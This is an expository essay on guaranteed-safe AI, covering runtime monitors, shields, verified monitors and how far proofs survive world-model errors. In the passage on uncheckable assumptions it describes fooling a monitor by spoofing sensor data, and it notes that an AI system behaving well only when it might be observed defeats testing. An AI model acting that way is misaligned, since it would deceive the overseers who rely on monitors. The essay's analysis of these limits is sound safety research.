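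A monitor that requires $x^+ = x + ft$ exactly would raise an alarm at almost every reading, because sensor readings are noisy. Engineers can add the noise to the model, prove safety again and derive a new monitor. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) shows what such a monitor has to check when the true value is hidden and each reading may be wrong by up to $\Delta$.

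Their solution requires a proof that the controller is safe for *every* true value that fits its reading. The monitor then only has to check that *some* pair of true values fits both readings and the model. If both conditions hold and no reading is ever wrong by more than $\Delta$, the system remains safe.

A monitor that compares only neighbouring readings can miss a slow drift. In one example, an aircraft must avoid another that the model assumes is flying at constant speed. The sensor is accurate to within $\Delta = 0.1$, so two successive readings may differ by up to 0.2. If each reading is only slightly higher than the last, every pair passes. After $n$ steps, the true speed may have changed by up to $2\Delta(n+1)$, which is 2.2 after ten steps, although the aircraft's original speed is only 0.5.

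The remedy is to remember which true values are still possible. Suppose the readings are 0.55, 0.45, 0.62 and 0.70:

| Reading | True speeds that fit this reading | True speeds that fit all readings so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.45 to 0.65 | 0.45 to 0.65 |
| 0.45 | 0.35 to 0.55 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 0.62 | 0.52 to 0.72 | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| 0.70 | 0.60 to 0.80 | none |

No two neighbouring readings differ by more than 0.2, so the simpler monitor accepts them all. The monitor with a memory raises an alarm at the fourth reading, because no constant speed fits all four. It needs to store only two numbers, the ends of the interval.

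Sensor noise still hides some deviations from the model. In simulations with perfect sensors and random disturbances, the monitors classified every step correctly. With noisy sensors, about 6% of the steps that the water-tank monitor accepted had departed from the model.

### Robots among moving obstacles

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, give a more realistic model to monitor. They could not prove that a robot never collides with anything, since a person can run into one that is standing still in a corner, so they proved several weaker properties. *Static safety* means the robot never hits a stationary obstacle. *Passive safety* means no collision happens while the robot is moving. *Passive friendly safety* also requires the robot to leave others enough room to stop, because a passively safe robot may halt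 right in front of somebody who can't stop in time. A fourth property makes the robot responsible only for the directions in which it can see.

For passive safety, the proof assumes very little about the obstacles. They may turn or change speed at any moment, as long as none exceeds a maximum speed $V$. A robot with speed $v$, acceleration $A$ and braking $b$ may accelerate for another period $T$ if its distance from every obstacle is greater than

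$$\frac{v^2}{2b} + \frac{Vv}{b} + \left(\frac{A}{b} + 1\right)\left(\frac{AT^2}{2} + T(v + V)\right).$$

For stationary obstacles ($V = 0$), this is the car's braking inequality. The terms with $V$ add the distance that an obstacle may cover before the robot stops. For a robot and a pedestrian who both move at 1 m/s, with $A = b = 1$ m/s² and $T = 0.1$ s, the total is 1.91 metres.

ModelPlex turned the robot's controller model into a monitor with 108 arithmetic and logical operators, which a computer can evaluate trivially. A monitor that also allowed for imprecise motors had 275, and one that allowed for noisy sensors had almost 11,000 and took about half an hour to derive. Mitsch and Platzer did not run the two larger monitors in simulation.

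The proof also covers whether the robot can make progress, since a robot that never moves is safe. To show that the robot can cross an intersection, Mitsch and colleagues had to assume that the other vehicle doesn't block it forever. They assumed that the vehicle always stays above some minimum speed. This seems more restrictive than assuming that it will eventually leave, but it is much easier to monitor, because two position readings can show that the vehicle is too slow, while no finite number of readings can show that it will never leave.

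### A warning that comes too late

An alarm is useful only if the system is still in a recoverable state when the backup controller takes effect:

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{react}} \ <\ t_{\text{recoverable}},$$

where $t_{\text{recoverable}}$ is how long the system remains recoverable after the assumption fails.

Suppose somebody runs towards the robot at 3 m/s, although the model assumes that nobody moves faster than 1 m/s. The robot is travelling at 1 m/s and first measures the runner's speed when the runner is 1.91 metres away. The monitor raises the alarm immediately and the robot brakes as hard as it can, but the two collide about half a second later. The robot is still moving at about 0.5 m/s, so passive safety has failed. The robot needed a full second to stop, during which it would have covered 0.5 metres and the runner 3, so the alarm had to come when they were more than 3.5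 metres apart. A longer-range sensor would help here, but a faster computer would not, because the monitor already raised the alarm as soon as it had the measurement.

Mitsch and Platzer prove two theorems about recovery. If the controller makes a bad choice, the system can replace that choice before it takes effect and stay safe. If the physics departs from the model, the second theorem guarantees only that the backup controller would have preserved safety if it had taken over at the last measurement that passed the monitor's check and the physics had then followed the model. That measurement can be up to one control period old when the monitor raises the alarm.

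Some assumptions stay untested until the system relies on them. The car from the shielding example travels at 10 m/s and may come within 10 metres of an obstacle before it has to brake fully. If the road is icy and full braking achieves only 2 m/s², a monitor can detect this within a tenth of a second of braking, because the car has slowed to 9.8 m/s instead of 9.5. Even though the monitor works correctly, this is too late, because the car now needs 25 metres to stop and hits the obstacle at about 7.7 m/s. The car would have to test its brakes earlier, while there is plenty of room, or slow down whenever the temperature is near freezing.

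### Assumptions that a monitor cannot check

Probabilities of rare events are a particularly awkward case for guaranteed-safe AI, whose guarantees often take the form of a bound on a small probability. Suppose a proof assumes that a part fails at most once in a million hours, but it really fails once in 100,000. The chance of seeing no failure in $n$ hours is $(1 - 10^{-5})^n$. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one,

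$$n \ \geq\ \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 10^{-5})} \ \approx\ 300{,}000 \text{ hours},$$

or 34 years for one machine. A thousand machines would need only 300 hours, but this works only if they are alike and fail independently. Even then, one failure would be weak evidence, because it would also happen with a probability of about 26% if the assumption were true. To confirm the assumed rate with 95% confidence would take about three million hours without a failure. And if the failure is catastrophic, the first useful observation is the catastrophe.

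Other assumptions concern quantities that the readings do not reveal. If the tank's level sensor always reads 0.2 litres too low, the differences between readings are still correct and agree with the model. The monitor therefore detects nothing wrong until the tank overflows and the reading stops rising at 0.8 litres. No analysis of the earlier readings could reveal the error, because a tank with a perfect sensor and 0.2 litres less water would have produced the same ones. The theorems for noisy sensors exclude this case by assuming that the error stays within $\Delta$. A second sensor that relies on different physics could test that assumption.

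An adversary can create the same situation on purpose. Somebody who controls the level sensor can run the engineers' own model and report whatever it predicts, so every check passes whatever the tank is doing. Any monitor that accepts normal data must also accept a perfect imitation of it. Checks on individual actions are harder to fool, provided the sensor readings are genuine. The controller monitor judges every action by the same formula, so an AI system gains nothing from it by behaving well for a month. The assumption that an AI system will behave in use as it did during testing has no such protection, because a system that behaves well whenever it might be observed gives the monitor only normal data.

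### Letting the data narrow the assumptions

When an unknown quantity affects the readings, engineers can use them to estimate it as well as to raise an alarm. Without an estimate, an engineer who doesn't know how well a train's brakes work has to assume they are poor, and the shield then makes the train brake far too early. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) leaves such quantities as symbols in the proof and lets the system estimate them while it runs.

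In one of their examples, a train has to stop before a given point on the track. When the AI orders an acceleration $u$, the train really accelerates by

$$a = \theta u + \varphi,$$

where nobody knows $\theta$ or $\varphi$ in advance. The shield works with a lower bound $\underline{\theta}$, an upper bound $\overline{\theta}$ and an upper bound $\overline{\varphi}$. If the strongest braking that the AI can order is $B$, the train is certain to slow down by at least $\underline{\theta}B - \overline{\varphi}$, so from speed $v$ it can stop within

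$$\frac{v^2}{2(\underline{\theta}B - \overline{\varphi})}.$$

Engineers prove once that the shield is safe for any bounds that contain the true values, so they don't have to repeat the proof when the bounds change.

For a train travelling at 20 m/s with $B = 1$ m/s², the shield has to allow 500 metres for stopping if the only known bounds are $\theta \geq 0.6$ and $\varphi \leq 0.2$. If measurements later show that $\theta \geq 0.8$ and $\varphi \leq 0.1$, the shield can allow 286 metres instead.

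The system gets these bounds by comparing what the AI ordered with what happened. Suppose the train's measured acceleration is 0.05 m/s² when the AI orders 0, and −0.40 when it orders −0.5. The unknown $\varphi$ affects both measurements equally, so it cancels out of their difference, and the estimate of $\theta$ is $0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9$. Each measurement contains random noise, so the system combines many such pairs and leaves a margin for error. Engineers write the rules for these inferences in a small special-purpose language. For each rule, the framework generates a statement that the engineers must prove before the system may use the rule.

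An unknown can also vary from place to place. In another example, the slope of the track is unknown but cannot change faster than a known rate. When the train measures the slope, the shield gets a tight bound at that point. It loosens the bound as the train moves away, until a new measurement tightens it again.

Feng and colleagues tested the framework in four case studies. They report that it kept the agents safe and could handle kinds of uncertainty that earlier adaptive shields could not. Because the conclusions come from noisy data, each has a small chance of being wrong, so the guarantee for the whole system is probabilistic. In some experiments, the agents learned how to use this permitted risk by choosing when to draw a conclusion from their data.

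The method replaces an assumption about a number with assumptions about the form of the equation and the noise. In the first train example, $\theta$ and $\varphi$ must be constant, the relation between order and effect must be a straight line, and the noise must follow a normal distribution with a known spread. The bounds can only become tighter. If the shield learns its bounds on dry rails, where the brakes work well, it keeps using them when it starts to rain, and the train may pass its stopping point. To cover rain, engineers would have to let the unknown vary, as in the slope example, and find a believable limit on how fast it can change. An adaptive shield therefore still needs a monitor for the assumptions it does not adapt.

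### Who verifies the monitor?

A monitor is itself a program, and a bug in it could let a false assumption pass. ModelPlex proves that its formula is right, but the formula is about real numbers, which computers generally cannot store exactly. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) closed this gap in *VeriPhy* with a chain of proofs, in three theorem provers, from the proved model to machine code. They tested the resulting controller and monitors on ordinary robotics hardware. The main remaining question is whether the physical surroundings behave as modelled, which the monitors check during operation.

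NASA's engineers already write monitors in Copilot, a language in which a monitor is a set of rules about streams of sensor data. For example, a thermostat might average the last five temperatures and turn the heating on when the average falls below 18 degrees. A compiler then translates the rules into C. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes CopilotVerifier, a tool built by a team from NASA and the software company Galois that checks each monitor after the compiler has translated it. This took less work than proving the compiler itself correct, which the team did not attempt.

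The tool proves that the rules and the C program raise the same alarms at every step, given the same data. It does this by matching their states step by step, as in the refinement proof for seL4. The tool also proves that the C program cannot crash or, in another mode, that it crashes only where the rules are undefined.

The team built the tool in just under a year, and it soon found bugs in Copilot's compiler, including unsafe memory use. In one case, the C code gave the sign of 0 as 1, while the rules defined it as 0. NASA's Langley Research Center has since flown drones with monitors checked this way, and the monitors warned of dangerous mode changes, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal.

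Scott and colleagues list what users still have to trust:

- **The C compiler.** CopilotVerifier examines the output of a widely used compiler, Clang, with its optimisations switched off. If engineers switch them on for the final version, they rely on Clang to optimise correctly.
- **The two formal models.** One describes what Copilot's rules mean and the other describes the compiled program. An error in either could make the proof worthless.
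- **Decimal arithmetic.** The tool checks that both versions perform the same floating-point operations in the same order, but not that the results are accurate.
- **The response to an alarm.** The user supplies the code that runs when the monitor detects a problem. The proof assumes that this code doesn't crash or overwrite the monitor's memory.

The tool also cannot check whether the rules express what the engineers meant. For the drones, the team used random tests rather than proofs to show that the monitors would stay within their time and memory limits. A monitor that raises the right alarm too late would still satisfy CopilotVerifier's theorem, because the theorem is stated in terms of steps rather than seconds.

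## How much of a guarantee survives a measured error in the world model?

When the position paper on guaranteed-safe AI came out, a reader asked how much a proof still guarantees if the real world deviates from the world model. A runtime monitor may detect the deviation, but engineers also need to know how much of the guarantee holds. They can often calculate this if they know how large the error can be.

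Dalrymple and colleagues give the simplest formula in a footnote. Suppose the specification covers $n$ steps and the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step. If a policy provably meets the specification in the model, one should believe it will also do so in the real world with probability at least $(1 - \varepsilon)^n$.

### From one step to a thousand

The footnote covers a policy that never fails in the model. *Coupling* can extend it to a policy that fails in the model with probability at most $\delta$. This means imagining the model and the real system side by side and making their random outcomes agree as often as possible.

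Take a single step in which a valve either opens or sticks. The model gives these outcomes probabilities of 90% and 10%, but the real probabilities are 88% and 12%. The two distributions have 88% of "opens" and 10% of "sticks" in common, so one can draw the outcomes jointly in such a way that they agree 98% of the time. Here $\varepsilon$ is 0.02. For a longer run, the argument goes as follows:

1. The model and the real system start in the same state.
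2. As long as they have agreed so far, the policy has the same history to act on in both, so it takes the same action.
3. Their next states then agree with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$.
4. They therefore agree for all $n$ steps with probability at least $(1 - \varepsilon)^n$.
5. If they agree throughout, the real system fails only if the model does.

So the real system can fail only if the model also fails or if the two part company at some step:

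$$P(\text{real failure}) \ \leq\ \delta + 1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^n.$$

Suppose engineers have proved that the failure probability is at most one in a million, so $\delta = 10^{-6}$. If the model's error rate $\varepsilon$ is at most one in 10,000 steps and the system runs for 1,000 steps, the bound rises to about 0.095, roughly 95,000 times $\delta$. Proving $\delta = 0$ would barely lower it. To keep the total near one in a million, $\varepsilon$ has to be about $10^{-9}$. Even if every error were detectable, confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take about three billion steps without an error, or nine and a half years at ten steps a second.

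Shorter runs weaken the guarantee less. Over ten steps, an error rate of one in 10,000 adds only 0.001. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends guarantees that cover short periods, after which the system shuts down or enters a safe mode unless it passes verification again. But without any intervention between them, 100 periods of ten steps still add up to a bound of 0.095. The breaks help only if the system checks the real state of the world during them and can still stop safely when something has gone wrong.

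### The simulation lemma

Reinforcement learning has a similar result from 2002, the *simulation lemma*. It limits the difference between the total reward that a model predicts for a policy and the total that the policy really earns. Future rewards usually count for less, by a factor of $\gamma$ per step. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, the largest possible total is $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 1,000 for $\gamma = 0.999$.

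For a model that has the right rewards but errs by up to $\varepsilon$ in its transitions, the original lemma limits the difference to

$$\frac{\gamma \varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, replace this with a better bound:

$$\frac{\gamma \varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma\varepsilon)}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.999$, the two compare as follows:

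| Error per step | Original bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 100 | 91 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 500 |
| 0.01 | 9,990 | 909 |

In the last row, the original lemma allows an error ten times as large as the largest possible total, so it rules nothing out. The usual proof adds another $\varepsilon$ to the bound on misplaced probability at every step, and after enough steps the bound exceeds 100%. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the two distributions overlap, as in the coupling argument. At least a fraction $1 - \varepsilon$ of the overlap remains after each step, so their bound on misplaced probability never exceeds 100%.

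They also prove that the bound cannot be improved, using an example with two states. A machine is either working, which earns a reward of 1 per step, or broken, which earns nothing. In the model, a working machine works forever. In reality, it breaks with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step and stays broken. The difference between the total reward in the model and in reality is exactly the bound. In the same example, a safety proof about the model would show that the machine never breaks, but after $n$ steps the real one has broken with probability $1 - (1-\varepsilon)^n$.

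The improvement matters less for safety than for reinforcement learning. A useful safety guarantee needs $n\varepsilon$ to be far below 1, and in that range the old and new bounds are nearly equal. A cleverer proof can't improve a guarantee that is based only on the size of the error. Improving it requires reducing the error or learning more about it, such as where it occurs and how far it can push the system.

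### Optimisers and the model's mistakes

All these bounds assume that $\varepsilon$ limits the error in every state and for every action the AI might choose. Given this, Lobel and Parr show that a policy optimised for the wrong model loses at most twice their bound compared with the truly best policy. The factor of two arises because the model can both underestimate the value of the best policy and overestimate the value of the chosen one.

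A low average error rate on past data is a much weaker assumption. Suppose a factory's operators opened a valve in only one of 10,000 steps. The model wrongly predicts that opening it is harmless and saves energy, but is right about everything else. On the factory's records, the model's error rate is one in 10,000. An AI that uses the model to save energy will open the valve whenever it can, so the model will be wrong at almost every step the AI takes.

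Even an AI that isn't trying to deceive anyone can choose a dangerous plan because the world model wrongly classified it as safe. Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 plans, of which 990 are dangerous and ten are safe, and the model classifies 99% of each kind correctly. About ten safe plans will pass the check, and so will about ten dangerous ones. Half of the plans that pass are therefore dangerous, even though the model classified 99% of all the plans correctly. If the dangerous ones appear to give better results, the AI will pick one of them.

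In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of learned world models, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude that predictive accuracy alone is not evidence of safety. They point out that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically, and that a planner's search determines which parts of the model matter most. In their hypothetical example, a robot approaches an obstacle that is hidden from view. If the robot's internal state loses the obstacle's position, the model predicts a clear path, the planner chooses it, and the robot may then be too slow to stop. They also warn that a model is weaker evidence about an AI system if the two are not independent, since a model and a system that share training data, for instance, may also share blind spots.

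Specifications have the same weakness. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once somebody makes it a target. A stand-in for "harm" may track real harm well in normal situations but not when an AI optimises for the stand-in. They therefore want specifications that an AI can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by optimising further. This seems sensible, but it solves only part of the problem, because an AI rewarded for finishing early still does better by choosing plans whose risks the model underestimates.

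A bound on the error for actions that nobody has taken has to come from physical knowledge, from tests that deliberately cover every action, or from a learning method whose uncertainty grows where data are scarce, because records of what people did don't include those actions. Dalrymple and colleagues see promise in Bayesian learning, which keeps many possible models and weights them by how well they explain the data, instead of committing to the best one. Exact Bayesian learning usually takes far too much computation, but they expect approximations to get closer to it as computing power increases. That is a reason to research these methods, though it doesn't yet give a value for $\varepsilon$.

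### Slightly wrong at every step

Many physical models are always slightly wrong. At 10 m/s, the shielded car is allowed to accelerate only if it has at least 11.4 metres free. If it accelerates with exactly that distance, a tenth of a second later it is moving at 10.2 m/s with 10.4 metres left. This is just enough to stop if the brakes slow it by 5 m/s every second, as the shield assumes. If they slow it by only 4 m/s every second, the car needs 13 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 4.6 m/s.

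The formula with $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ is useless here. The model predicts one exact position and the car reaches another at every step of braking, so the two distributions have nothing in common and $\varepsilon$ is 1. The bound would be the same if the brakes were missing. To distinguish weak brakes from missing ones, engineers have to measure the error as a distance:

| Real braking | Extra distance needed | Speed at impact |
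|---|---|---|
| 4.9 m/s² | 0.2 m | 1.4 m/s |
| 4.5 m/s² | 1.2 m | 3.2 m/s |
| 4 m/s² | 2.6 m | 4.6 m/s |
| 2 m/s² | 15.6 m | 7.9 m/s |

For small errors, the extra stopping distance is roughly proportional to the error. The impact speed falls only with the square root of the error, so brakes that are 2% too weak still cause a collision at 1.4 m/s. The car needs only 20 centimetres more to stop, but the guarantee of "no collision" fails completely. A 3-metre buffer would restore the guarantee for any braking of at least 3.9 m/s². In cases like this, the guarantee survives if the designers left enough room for the error.

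### How input-to-state safety sets the buffer

Engineers often choose such buffers by judgement. Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, mention earlier experiments in which small sensing errors took vehicles over the edges of narrow lanes and delays led to collisions between flying robots. The standard remedy was to add a buffer, but they found no existing theory for calculating the size needed.

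Their method starts from a function $h$ that is positive inside the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. For a car, $h$ could be the free distance minus the stopping distance. If the controller can always keep $h$ from falling too fast, $h$ is a *control barrier function*. In the simplest case, the condition is

$$\dot{h} \ \geq\ -\lambda h,$$

where $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\lambda$ is a positive constant. The closer the system gets to the edge, the more slowly it may approach, so it never crosses.

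Now add a disturbance of size at most $d$ to the controller's commands, perhaps because the brakes respond too weakly or the road slopes. Suppose that the controller can still guarantee

$$\dot{h} \ \geq\ -\lambda h - \iota(d),$$

where $\iota(d)$ is zero without a disturbance and grows with its size. If $h$ ever falls as low as $-\iota(d)/\lambda$, the right-hand side is zero, so $h$ can't fall any further. The system may leave the safe region, but only by a limited amount, and the limit shrinks to nothing as the disturbance does. Kolathaya and Ames call such a system *input-to-state safe*. Designers who know $d$ can draw the edge of the safe region that much further from the real hazard.

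Systems don't get this property automatically by being safe in the model. In one of Kolathaya and Ames's examples, a quantity $x$ has to stay at or below 2 and changes according to

$$\dot{x} = -x + x^2 u,$$

where $u$ is the controller's command. Doing nothing is provably safe, because with $u = 0$ any positive $x$ shrinks. But suppose a constant disturbance of 1 reaches the system instead of 0. If $x$ starts at 2, it now grows ever faster and passes every limit within 0.7 units of time. The proof was correct, and nothing in it indicated that the system was so fragile.

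They fix this with the command $u = -x^2$, which pushes back harder as $x$ grows. With this controller, $x$ never exceeds $2 + d^2/4$. A disturbance of 1 can take it to 2.25 at most, and one of 0.1 to 2.0025. The two controllers are equally safe in the exact model, so a proof about that model alone can't show which one to use.

*Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (2022) measured how a real automated truck's acceleration differed from the acceleration its controller commanded, and used input-to-state safety to design a more robust controller. Controllers made robust in this way are usually more cautious. In *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2021), a simulated truck left its safe region, though without crashing, when its controller ignored the disturbance. A robust controller kept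 the truck inside the region but farther behind the vehicle ahead. The method remains in use, for example in *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026).

The theorem still needs a bound on the disturbance. Kolathaya and Ames remark that the guarantee becomes uninteresting for large disturbances, because the enlarged region reaches far into unsafe territory. Their definition also covers only errors that act like an unwanted addition to the command, so it does not cover an error such as leaving a second car out of the model.

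### Proving safety for a whole range of models

Engineers can also put the error into the model and prove safety for everything that model allows, instead of adding a buffer to a finished design. Haesaert, Soudjani and Abate (2017), in *Temporal logic control of general Markov decision processes by approximate policy refinement*, do this when they replace a complicated model with a simpler one. They allow the two models to differ by a bounded distance in their outputs and a bounded amount in their probabilities, which combines the two kinds of error discussed above. If a controller meets a specification on the simple model with this much room for error, a matching controller also meets it on the complicated one. Engineers can calculate the difference between these models because both are mathematical objects, but they have to estimate the difference between a model and the real world.

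A *robust MDP* is a Markov decision process with a set of possible probabilities for each action instead of exact values. It is a simple case of the set-valued world model in the definition of GS AI. The verifier assumes that the worst probabilities in the set apply each time an action is taken.

This can give a much better guarantee than adding $1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^n$ at the end, because that formula counts every error as a disaster. Suppose a robot crosses 1,000 tiles, only ten of which are next to a ledge. At each step, an error moves it to a neighbouring tile with probability at most 1 in 10,000. On the other 990 tiles, the robot can correct its course after an error. A robust model includes this, so its worst-case probability of a fall caused by an error is about 0.001 instead of 0.095.

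*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) presents a shield for such models. The shield tracks the probability of a violation that it may still allow. Suppose it may still allow 5%, and an action leads to a narrow bridge with a probability somewhere between 10% and 20%, and otherwise to open ground, which is safe. Even the most careful agent falls off the bridge 20% of the time. The worst case is 20% of 20%, or 4%, so the shield permits the action. If the range went up to 30%, the worst case would be 6% and the shield would block it.

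The agent must also decide in advance how to divide the remaining budget among the states it might reach next. This avoids the problem in Heck and colleagues' coin-toss example, where the shield had no information about what the robot would have done on the other road. Here the robot must assign all of its permitted risk to one road before the toss. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every agent that follows their shield stays within the limit and that, under certain conditions, a safe agent loses little or no reward by following it.

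To get the ranges, the researchers try each action many times in each state, count the results, and compute an interval that contains the true probability with high confidence. If none of 100 trials ends in a fall, a 95% interval for the probability of falling reaches up to 3.6%. After 10,000 trials without a fall, it reaches only 0.037%. A model that uses the observed frequency would set the probability to zero in both cases.

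That is why shields based on such point estimates fail. If an action really causes a fall 5% of the time, there is about a 60% chance that ten trials will show no falls, and the shield will then treat the action as perfectly safe. Because the samples cover every action in every state, the intervals also hold for actions the agent later comes to prefer, which meets the condition that an average over past behaviour can't.

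Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shield on two versions each of three simulated tasks: streaming media, crossing a grid with bombs, and a small Pac-Man game with one ghost. They sampled each action in each state between 10 and 20,000 times and set the overall confidence at 95%. The robust shields met the required safety level whenever they could be built. The shield based on point estimates often violated the limit at small and moderate sample sizes, although its agents frequently earned high rewards. With many samples, agents with robust shields earned almost as much as agents whose shields had the exact probabilities.

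Each safety figure comes from only 15 episodes, averaged over three repetitions. That can expose a bad shield but is too few to confirm that a shield is good, since an agent with a 5% chance of failure in each episode has a 46% chance of completing all 15 without failing. The case for the robust shield therefore rests mainly on the theorem, which involves two probabilities that are easy to confuse. With 95% confidence, all the true values lie within the intervals, and the probability of a violation is then at most the chosen limit. In the other 5% of cases, the theorem guarantees nothing for any episode. The intervals widen only slowly as the required confidence increases.

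No number of samples can show that an unseen outcome is impossible. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that they already know which outcomes each action can have, or that every possible outcome has some minimum probability. Under the second assumption, enough samples make it very unlikely that they have missed a possible outcome.

The samples in these experiments came from a simulator. The Pac-Man shield ignores the coins and tracks only the positions and directions of Pac-Man and the ghost, but that still gives 4,624 states. At 20,000 samples per state, each action requires more than 90 million trials, many of them starting when the ghost is about to catch Pac-Man. Nobody would run so many trials, or such dangerous ones, with real cars and pedestrians. If engineers use a simulator instead, the ranges account for uncertainty about the simulator's probabilities but not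 for the difference between the simulator and real traffic.

### Are models wide enough to be true too wide to be useful?

In the Pac-Man game where Pac-Man sometimes slips, small samples left ranges so wide that no shield could meet the required safety level. Critics of GS AI expect the same problem with any model of the wider world that accurately reflects its uncertainty. Hatfield-Dodds, who was offered co-authorship of the position paper, makes this argument in a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* and calls the idea that useful sound overapproximations are feasible "risible".

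Other sceptics illustrate the problem with computer code. Suppose a world model has to predict whether running a program will let an attacker in. A program with an undiscovered vulnerability can look almost exactly like a safe one. If the model can't tell them apart, being cautious means never running any program. If it can, it must understand code nearly as well as the AI it is supposed to check, and being cautious has added very little.

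Ammann replies with an example from biology. Predicting how ill a virus will make somebody would require an impossible simulation of the whole body. Ammann argues that guaranteeing the virus can't infect people at all only requires checking whether any of its proteins could pair with a protein on the surface of human cells to let it in. This takes a model of a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. The test would also reject some helpful gene therapies, which need to enter cells too.

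This example is a good answer to the claim that wide models permit nothing. Most DNA that a laboratory might order has nothing to do with entering human cells, so a rule that wrongly blocks some therapies still permits a lot of useful work. The example is less convincing as evidence that such a model could be built soon, because somebody would have to prove that the calculation never misses a dangerous pair of proteins, and Ammann agrees that the full scheme is too hard for current methods. The scheme also covers only infection of human cells, so it would miss a virus that destroys crops, for example.

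Ammann's other example is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that learned in a simulation. The designers found the contact between the ball and the bat's soft rubber hardest to model, but three extra springs represented it well enough for the robot to beat most people. Ammann notes that this model has no certified error bound. Nobody has shown that it meets the critics' request for a model that is both useful and sound.

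The objection about code has become weaker since the critics raised it. A cautious rule can block any program that comes without a proof of the required security properties, so there is no need to predict which programs contain vulnerabilities. The AI that wrote the program can be asked to supply the proof. This rule would have blocked nearly all software when such proofs took years of expert work, but Claude has now proved such properties for more than a hundred libraries, so a good deal of software could still run. The checker can be far simpler than the AI, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Vulnerabilities that the proved properties don't cover can still get through.

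No comparable proof exists for the effects of a conversation. Another commenter on Ammann's post asked how anyone could write down a sound overapproximation of human psychology. One suggestion was to assume that people are safe from any manipulation that takes fewer than $N$ bits of information, and to keep the AI's communication below that limit. The post describes a mechanism that would help. If a task has exactly one correct solution and the AI must prove its answer is correct, it can only give that solution or decline, so it chooses at most one bit of what it conveys. But nobody knows a safe value for $N$, and 20 such choices are enough to pick out one of a million messages. The limit would also rule out ordinary conversation.

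Dalrymple and colleagues give a more general reason for optimism. Many of the worst scenarios involve an AI that can make complicated plans and carry them out reliably. If the world is predictable enough for that, they argue, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. I think this establishes less than they need, because it suggests only that an accurate model would exist somewhere inside the AI, perhaps spread over billions of parameters. People would still need to be able to extract that model, bound its errors and check a proof against it.

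A wide model's usefulness seems to depend on how clearly safe and harmful actions differ in terms the model can express. For a braking car, the difference is a few metres, so a model that is wrong by one metre can still be useful. For persuasion, nobody knows what the relevant quantity is. Ammann accepts a limit of this kind and considers GS AI unpromising for chatbots and for problems that depend on what particular individuals do, but recommends it for areas that are scientifically well understood and have little chaotic behaviour, such as electrical grids and supply chains.

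Hatfield-Dodds objects that advocates discuss such closed domains when arguing that guarantees are feasible, but AI systems in general when arguing that they are necessary. The commenter who asked about psychology wanted an estimate of how much economically valuable work falls in the domains where guarantees are feasible. Ammann's post lists many promising uses, from securing water supplies to rewriting critical software, but gives no figure.

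## What happens when the world model leaves something out?

All the calculations for an imprecise model start from a number for its error, such as one wrong prediction in 10,000 steps or brakes that are 2% too weak. Nobody has such a number for something the model leaves out entirely.

Suppose engineers test a warehouse robot's world model for 30,000 steps and find no wrong predictions. They can conclude with 95% confidence that its error rate is at most one in 10,000 under the conditions they tested. Then the warehouse installs a glass door. The robot's laser scanner shines through the glass, and the model has no state in which the scanner shows a clear path but the path is blocked. The model is therefore wrong every time the robot faces the closed door. The engineers estimated the error rate correctly for the building without the door, but that estimate doesn't bound collisions once the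 door is installed.

The safety proof is still valid. It establishes that the specification holds in every member of $\mathcal{M}$, the set of worlds that the model allows. The real warehouse is now outside that set, so the proof puts no limit on the probability of a collision there. Engineers who know that braking varies can widen the model's range for braking, but they can't extend the model to include a door that none of them has thought of.

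No general formula gives the probability that a model leaves out something important. The best evidence comes from people trying to break systems that others had proved correct.

### Sixteen bugs around three proofs

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of the same data on several servers. Each had a machine-checked proof that the copies stay consistent in a precisely defined sense. The researchers read the code, compared the systems with each other, and ran them on a simulated network and disk that misbehaved in ways real ones can. They found 16 bugs:

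| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi cleared its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool overlooked a message that the prover had crashed, and reported the program as verified |
| Specifications | 2 | A check in one of Chapar's client programs tested a condition that was always true |

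They searched for more than eight months and found no mistakes in how the systems implemented the protocols themselves. They also looked at a year of bug reports for four unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are much larger and do far more. But the protocols are notoriously hard to implement, so the absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems is good evidence that the proofs worked where they applied. A mistake in proved code can survive only if the specification or the verifier has a matching mistake.

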